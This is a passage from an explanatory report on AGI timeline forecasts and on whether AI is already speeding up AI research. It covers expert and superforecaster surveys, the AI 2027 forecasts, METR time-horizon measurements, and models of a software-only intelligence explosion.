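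### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has since run four much larger surveys. For the first, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They used a much stricter definition of HLMI, which requires unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could carry out most professions but not surgery would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not this one.

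Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the median person's date. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 20%, the average is 43% but the median is 20%.

A separate group of respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do all *occupations* better and more cheaply than people.

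| Survey taken in | All tasks, 50% likely by | All occupations, 50% likely by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The date for all tasks barely moved in six years. A separate survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060, though its definition required only "almost every" task. The date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023, 15% of those they contacted.

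AI Impacts took its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the result as 2042, based on 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers are also two years old, so they predate the recent proofs in mathematics and nearly all of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

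In the 2016 survey, forecasts differed greatly by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict the answers. If the forecasts reflected expertise, seniority and citations would probably matter more than where someone took a first degree.

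### Why "all tasks" gave 2047 and "all occupations" gave 2116

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, however, the forecast dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but both groups were random samples of the same researchers.

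Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, though they list several differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

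The most likely explanation seems to be the exercise of imagining the last job. A date for "all" depends entirely on the hardest case, and someone who has just pictured a specific difficult job will probably give a later date than someone who imagines a typical task. If so, the people asked about tasks weren't answering the question as worded, and 2047 is closer to a date for *most* tasks.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year in which HLMI would be 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift was still real, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings, and even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 figure of 37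 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when HLMI will arrive.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Survey respondents also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, described to them as making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

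The answers to more specific questions were almost as stable. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 50% or 60% chance within 30 years, depending on the survey.

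ChatGPT and its successors thus changed researchers' views about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about what would happen afterward. This makes some sense, since a better chatbot is only weak evidence of how well AI could improve itself.

### Asking forecasters instead

People who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting it, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asks superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on other questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified in an earlier tournament on geopolitics, and some on the public site Good Judgment Open. They have stayed accurate on such questions for several years, but forecasting next year's elections may require different skills from forecasting the technology of 2050.

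In the summer of 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. To avoid arguments over definitions, the institute asked when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this about a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the tournament ended.

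The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, held in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

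- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as a human costs to employ.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and expected it in 2047.

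The 2050 date assumes that the panel will eventually agree that AGI exists, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be a misleading summary. The chance that the panel ever agrees is 80%, and the chance that it does so by 2050, if it ever does, is 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which on these figures happens around 2057. However, AGI could exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it did, and the response to GPT-6 Astra suggests that this delay could be long.

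Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are earlier. The median forecast for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). One of the criteria, that the system can assemble a model car, is quite demanding. Users are volunteers who choose which questions to answer, so people with a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented.

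The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent than any of these, but much smaller. It asked about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its training. Besides the 22% who thought that such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must think that a breakthrough is necessary and also that AGI is already here or will arrive within five years. Doubts about current methods are therefore a poor indicator of when a researcher expects AGI.

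### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

In its first round, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and can book a family holiday. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer.

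The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The panel's average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which the institute at first reported as probabilities. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of the vote isn't a probability. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress should answer 23%, whether they are certain of that split or only consider it the best guess. In either case, they haven't said that rapid progress has a 23% chance of being the best description.

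The criticism is correct, and the institute changed its wording. The updated discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the result as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

Another complaint was that the "slow" scenario is already ambitious and that respondents had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that "closest match" covers anything slower. That is logically fair, but the labels could still lead respondents to think that a dishwasher-loading robot is the least to expect.

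By December 2026 the scenarios have a different problem, because AI has progressed unevenly across the abilities they describe. The slow scenario has AI rarely producing new solutions to difficult problems, which was out of date in mathematics within a year. Household robots still have some way to go to reach even that scenario. A panelist choosing the closest match in 2030 may have to decide whether progress in mathematics matters more than progress in household robotics.

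### "AI 2027" and its changing dates

The best-known dated forecast of recent years comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him the following year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the new forecast, admits that the 2021 forecast got some things wrong, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The 2021 forecast got the general course of events mostly right, two years before most people had heard of language models.

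"AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. This sets off an intelligence explosion, which produces superintelligence by early 2028. The year in the title wasn't the authors' median forecast. Eli Lifland, one of them, expected AI to surpass the best human programmers around 2030.

The group's forecasts use several milestones, and much of the confusion about its dates comes from mixing them up:

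- An *automated coder* can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all AI research, so that human researchers are no longer useful.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* matches the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which makes it the closest of the three to AGI.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027 |
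| December 2025 | New model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old one |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to later dates, mainly because it had changed its calculation rather than because of new events, according to its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old and new models both extrapolate METR's time horizons, the length of software task that an AI can complete, and then adjust for how much AI speeds up its own development. The new model assumed that AI would help researchers less before coding was fully automated. Newspapers nevertheless treated the change as news about AI. A typical example is the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline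 for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February 2026 the group found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario, and it expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

The dates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier. In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The forecasters called this the biggest reason for their next revision, which put their medians for a superhuman AI researcher between May and November 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

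In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Eleven months later, he expected a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027, an outcome he had previously given less than a 10% chance. Forecasters should react this way to surprising evidence, but another surprise could move the date by years in either direction.

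The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports these updates in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but thinks that some people are overreacting. He argues that they should have reached most of these conclusions months earlier, from what the companies were already saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### How past forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AGI itself, so only predictions of smaller steps can be checked. The 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but that was the likely outcome even if the forecast was right. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

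Researchers have tended to predict AI's advances in mental work too late. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. In 2023 they gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved only three years later. The same survey expected AI to need 17 years to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and nothing so far suggests that this forecast was too late.

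The 2023 respondents also named occupations they expected to be among the last automated. The largest category was their own field, computer and mathematical work, which now looks like a strange choice. People probably see the difficulties of their own job most clearly and assume that other jobs have fewer.

Superforecasters have done no better. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability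 by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A more enthusiastic group predicted a single year of AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people, mostly followers of a website about AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

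| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
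| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the test-score forecasts were close. The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was already out of date, and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good record of forecasting next year's test scores doesn't show whose AGI date to trust.

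The AI Impacts date for all tasks has moved earlier in every survey since 2016. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move to an earlier date, they should move there now. Four surveys with different respondents aren't enough to prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers have been slow to adjust their forecasts.

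Some of the earliest forecasts relied on little more than trends in hardware. Around 2000, Shane Legg, like Kurzweil, predicted AGI in the late 2020s by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a better record than one would expect, but it has also failed. In 1988 Hans Moravec used it to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a more elaborate version that estimated the computing power needed to *train* a brain-like system, and got a median of 2050. Cotra, who now works at METR, said in November 2026 that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

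### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain part of the disagreement between forecasts. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with a LEAP panel's forecast of AGI in 2050 if AI can do research long before it can match top professionals in every office job. Dates for HLMI should be later than those for AGI, because HLMI includes physical work. But precise definitions won't remove all of the disagreement, because the gap between forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" shows that people can give very different dates for nearly the same thing.

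Survey results also depend on who answers. An AGI conference, a Greek professional association and an AI newsletter each attract different people. Surveys of published researchers miss many people at the leading companies who have seen unreleased models. Those people have better information about what is coming, but they may have joined because they already expected AGI soon.

Leaders of AI companies may also have money at stake in their forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Musk's deadline has passed without such a system. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a few months from now. Redwood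 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely but gave the company some credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

Early dates help AI companies raise money, which is a good reason to discount what their executives say in public, but fundraising doesn't fully explain early dates. Legg made his prediction about ten years before co-founding DeepMind. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now wants the industry to pause, and his dates are earlier than those of most executives. People who warn about AI have interests and friendships too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world, where Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, another prominent forecaster. Agreement among a few people who talk to each other constantly is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

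Some disagreement remains despite this. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take several decades. The two disagree more about what high test scores mean for real work than about how fast scores will rise.

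In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam sides with Erdil on that question. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that it handles far shorter tasks in messy everyday research than METR's tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than "AI 2027" or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This challenges the early dates more directly than any survey does, because those dates depend on test results carrying over to research.

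METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress came from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that competitors could use it. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The strongest pieces of evidence for and against 2027 therefore come from different companies, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is ahead or has measured something else.

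## 2023–2026: whether AI can speed up AI research before it is general

The forecasts for 2027 concern AI that can do AI research, which isn't the same as AGI. A superhuman AI researcher might still be very bad at teaching a class or negotiating a lease, and an automated coder might need people to decide which experiments are worth running. Since 2023, language models have improved faster at programming than at most other jobs, so AI looks increasingly likely to start speeding up AI research before any machine matches people at everything.

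In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. Whether such a speed-up can lead to further speed-ups depends largely on how quickly research gets harder.

### The condition for a software-only explosion

Chip factories take years to build, so most recent models ask whether AI could improve through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. The simplest version assumes that AI already does all the research:

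1. Let software quality be the amount of research that AI does per chip. If quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research each month.
2. The easiest ideas go first, so each doubling of quality takes more research than the one before, say d times as much.
3. The next doubling therefore takes d/2 times as long as the last.

The doublings speed up if d is below 2 and slow down if it is above 2. For them to speed up, doubling the quality of the software has to more than double the quality that a month of research adds. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

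| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 1.9 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2.3 times | 6.9 months | 10.5 months | 10 years |

Below the threshold, progress keeps slowing down, but it can still be large. In the bottom row, which is below the threshold, software gets a thousand times better in ten years.

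The threshold is lower than 2 if adding researchers makes each one less productive, for example because some pursue the same idea. If twice as many researchers do only 1.7 times as much useful work, d has to be below 1.7.

Economists usually express the condition in terms of r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The threshold is r = 1. The top row of the table has an r of about 1.7 and the bottom row about 0.83, which is also a published estimate for chess programs. Estimates for computer vision are around 1.2, and one for language models is 1.89. Only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1.

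Ord notes that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which the amount of research AI can do grows but its intelligence does not. He treats them as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. They could if quality and quantity were interchangeable. Tadepalli splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

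An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of artificial labour doesn't grow.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never does all of the research. People keep a share of the tasks that shrinks towards zero, and an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks quickly enough. This is the clearest formal version of the idea that the loop doesn't need AGI, or even a complete superhuman AI researcher.

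Software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives an efficiency score of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and takes that length from METR's time horizons. On this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do, so three doublings would leave them with about 6%. Tadepalli attributes a little less than half of the increase in horizons to software and the rest to growth in computing power. The resulting capability score is 3.45, far above the threshold.

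That figure seems too generous. If length were all that mattered, agents would be about equally good at different kinds of work of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on its own research, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Differences in length may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. A few short tasks that AI can't do would be enough to slow the loop.

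Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. The paper warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help more in answering the question than more measurements of what AI can do.

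### When it would happen, and when anyone could tell

An r above the threshold doesn't mean that an explosion is close. As an illustration, Li and colleagues use an r of about 1.39 and software that starts out doubling roughly every 4.5 months. Their equation then becomes infinite after about 17 months. As with earlier hyperbolic curves, this only means that the model must have stopped working by then. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, the same equation takes nearly eight years to become infinite, and with an r of 1.01 it takes more than fifty.

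Li and colleagues focus more on luck. In their model, new ideas arrive at random times, and more often as the software improves. If every idea improves the software by 10%, the date of the explosion has a standard deviation of a little over two months. If progress comes from rare ideas that each double the software's quality, the average wait is 19 months and the standard deviation is seven months. The forecast doesn't become relatively more precise as the explosion approaches. With the rare, large ideas, the standard deviation is more than a third of the average remaining time, whether that time is a year or a week.

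They also work out how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. They assume the observer sees every idea arrive and knows both the original rate and how fast it would rise under acceleration. If each idea improves the software by 10% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, their formula requires about 30 ideas. By then the software is about 16 times better, and 11 of the expected 17 months have passed. If each idea improved the software by 1%, ideas would arrive more often, and the observer could tell after about seven months.

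People outside the AI companies mainly see product releases and test scores, and even insiders may not know for months which ideas mattered. AI research could therefore be accelerating well before there is convincing evidence of it.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is now the most widely used evidence on acceleration. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then fitted a curve to find each model's horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

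In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it had even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, in about ten months a model would have even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person a month, and in a little under two years, one that takes a year.

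Long horizons are difficult to measure, though. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discussed error bars that ran from 5 to 66 hours that spring. That range covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress, so it was hard to tell whether the trend had sped up.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a more basic complaint, that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to provide much evidence about real work. Software scores the answers, no task involves cooperating or competing with others, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR had listed these differences from real work itself. Witkin also argues that METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people.

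The complaint seems partly right, based on OpenAI's figures. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a horizon of 27 hours should do much better. Naam thinks this gap undermines the early forecasts.

But OpenAI's agents are improving quickly on real work too. In March they had completed only 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Such changes could lower the success rate, if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder work, or raise it, if researchers learn what agents do well and choose tasks that suit them.

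### Doing research and judging it

Trial-and-error training has made AI much better at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

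Poor judgment matters more when experiments are expensive. Suppose one idea in twenty works. At $100 a test, an agent with no judgment can try all twenty for $2,000, which is less than a researcher costs for a week. At $1 million a test, trying them all costs $20 million, and someone who can narrow the list to the best five saves $15 million. Experiments on small models are usually cheap, but the largest training runs are very expensive, so people may keep control of the most expensive decisions long after they have stopped writing code.

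Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one case, a researcher had the main idea, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others said that agents still lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close checking.

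### How much faster research has become

Estimates of the present speed-up mostly fall between about 1.5 and 4 times, depending on the measure. The highest come from self-reports. METR cites reported productivity gains of around fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in one of its own studies, and notes that both reports advise great caution. People can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, especially when it removes work they find tedious.

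Counting code can also mislead, because research depends on other inputs too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this means coding agents have more than doubled research output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if code and all other inputs contribute equally to research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then eight times as much code with the same amount of everything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

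OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median researcher said they would trade 40% of the team's headcount. If researchers value a team of six with agents as much as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but it required researchers to compare the agents with something whose value they knew.

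An experiment would be better evidence than any of these. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. But the study was a small pilot with only one task, and AI does best on tasks that, like this one, have a measurable goal.

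The most important estimate covers a whole company, Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. That finding rests partly on the company's main index of ability, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's caution that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

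Anthropic had set itself a threshold for stronger precautions, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models hadn't reached that point. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they probably had.

A twofold speed-up would be remarkable, but it isn't an explosion. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then held steady, progress would follow a steeper exponential curve. The loop depends on whether the next generation of models raises the factor to three or four, and does so in less time than the first doubling took. One year of data from one company can't show this. METR was told that most of the gain came from AI helping people, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

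### The case that chips will hold the loop back

Artificial researchers run on chips, and they also need chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion. A company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips would have a very long queue for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and includes only those that run the artificial researchers.

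The omission could easily change the result. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains with staff growth, but the companies' stock of chips was also growing quickly over the same years. If some of the gains came from having more chips for experiments, researchers contributed less than the comparison implies, and the efficiency score of 1.07 could fall below 1.

Research on where past gains came from strengthens this objection to the loop. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Such an innovation might halve the compute needed for a small run but cut it by 99% for a huge one. Researchers limited to today's chips would get only the benefit available at today's scale. The many small innovations that work equally well at any size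 made up less than a tenth of the total improvement.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that much past progress depended on scale, but says this could support either side, depending on the rest of the model. This dependence also makes past rates of progress a worse guide to future ones, for both optimistic and pessimistic calculations.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, grow in proportion to computing power. If computing power grows only as fast as OpenAI had projected, AI with an 80% chance of completing a month-long task arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The calculation uses data from 2019 to 2025, when people did nearly all the research. It gives good reason to expect a delay if AI does little to speed up AI research, but it doesn't measure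 how large that speedup will be.

The main reply is that better researchers would get more out of each experiment. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that AI could remove subtle bugs, monitor experiments constantly and stop the hopeless ones early. Some thought this would save little, others that it could save a great deal. The gains are probably largest for small experiments, where writing the code often costs more than running it. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones, because some methods work at one size and fail at another.

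Forethought also replies that economists' estimates of how easily labour can replace equipment come from other industries. In AI research, a clever software change can achieve as much as adding many chips, which isn't true in a car factory. Forethought concludes that there's a good chance chips won't slow an explosion until its late stages. This seems plausible for the first few doublings, when there is still waste to remove, but less so for the twentieth.

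At Anthropic, METR found no sign that chips, data or a shortage of ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic then removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge the part of the assessment most relevant to this objection.

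### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most described the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. They disagreed about what comes next. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

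Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating many is easy. A year later, models were weak at scoring arguments in METR's tests, which fits this view.

People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the divide to people inside having watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Some at the companies acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. One PhD student said that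 raising the subject in academia could make a person look like a crackpot. Since both groups have incentives that could bias their views, neither group's majority view is strong evidence on its own.

The sample is too small and too selective to measure opinion in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some through earlier participants and looked for those who had already thought about the question. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave and as a record of what counted as impressive at the time. One company researcher named a horizon of 40 hours as a milestone and guessed that it might take another five doublings. By METR's November measurements, public models are now less than one doubling away from 40 hours.

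Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about release, half expected companies to reserve for their own use any models that could seriously accelerate AI research. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the risk of helping competitors, and ten mentioned that chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. If companies do this, public models will become a worse guide to how much AI is speeding up AI research as that effect grows. METR's estimate for Anthropic already depended partly on three models that the public hadn't seen.

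### What might follow AGI

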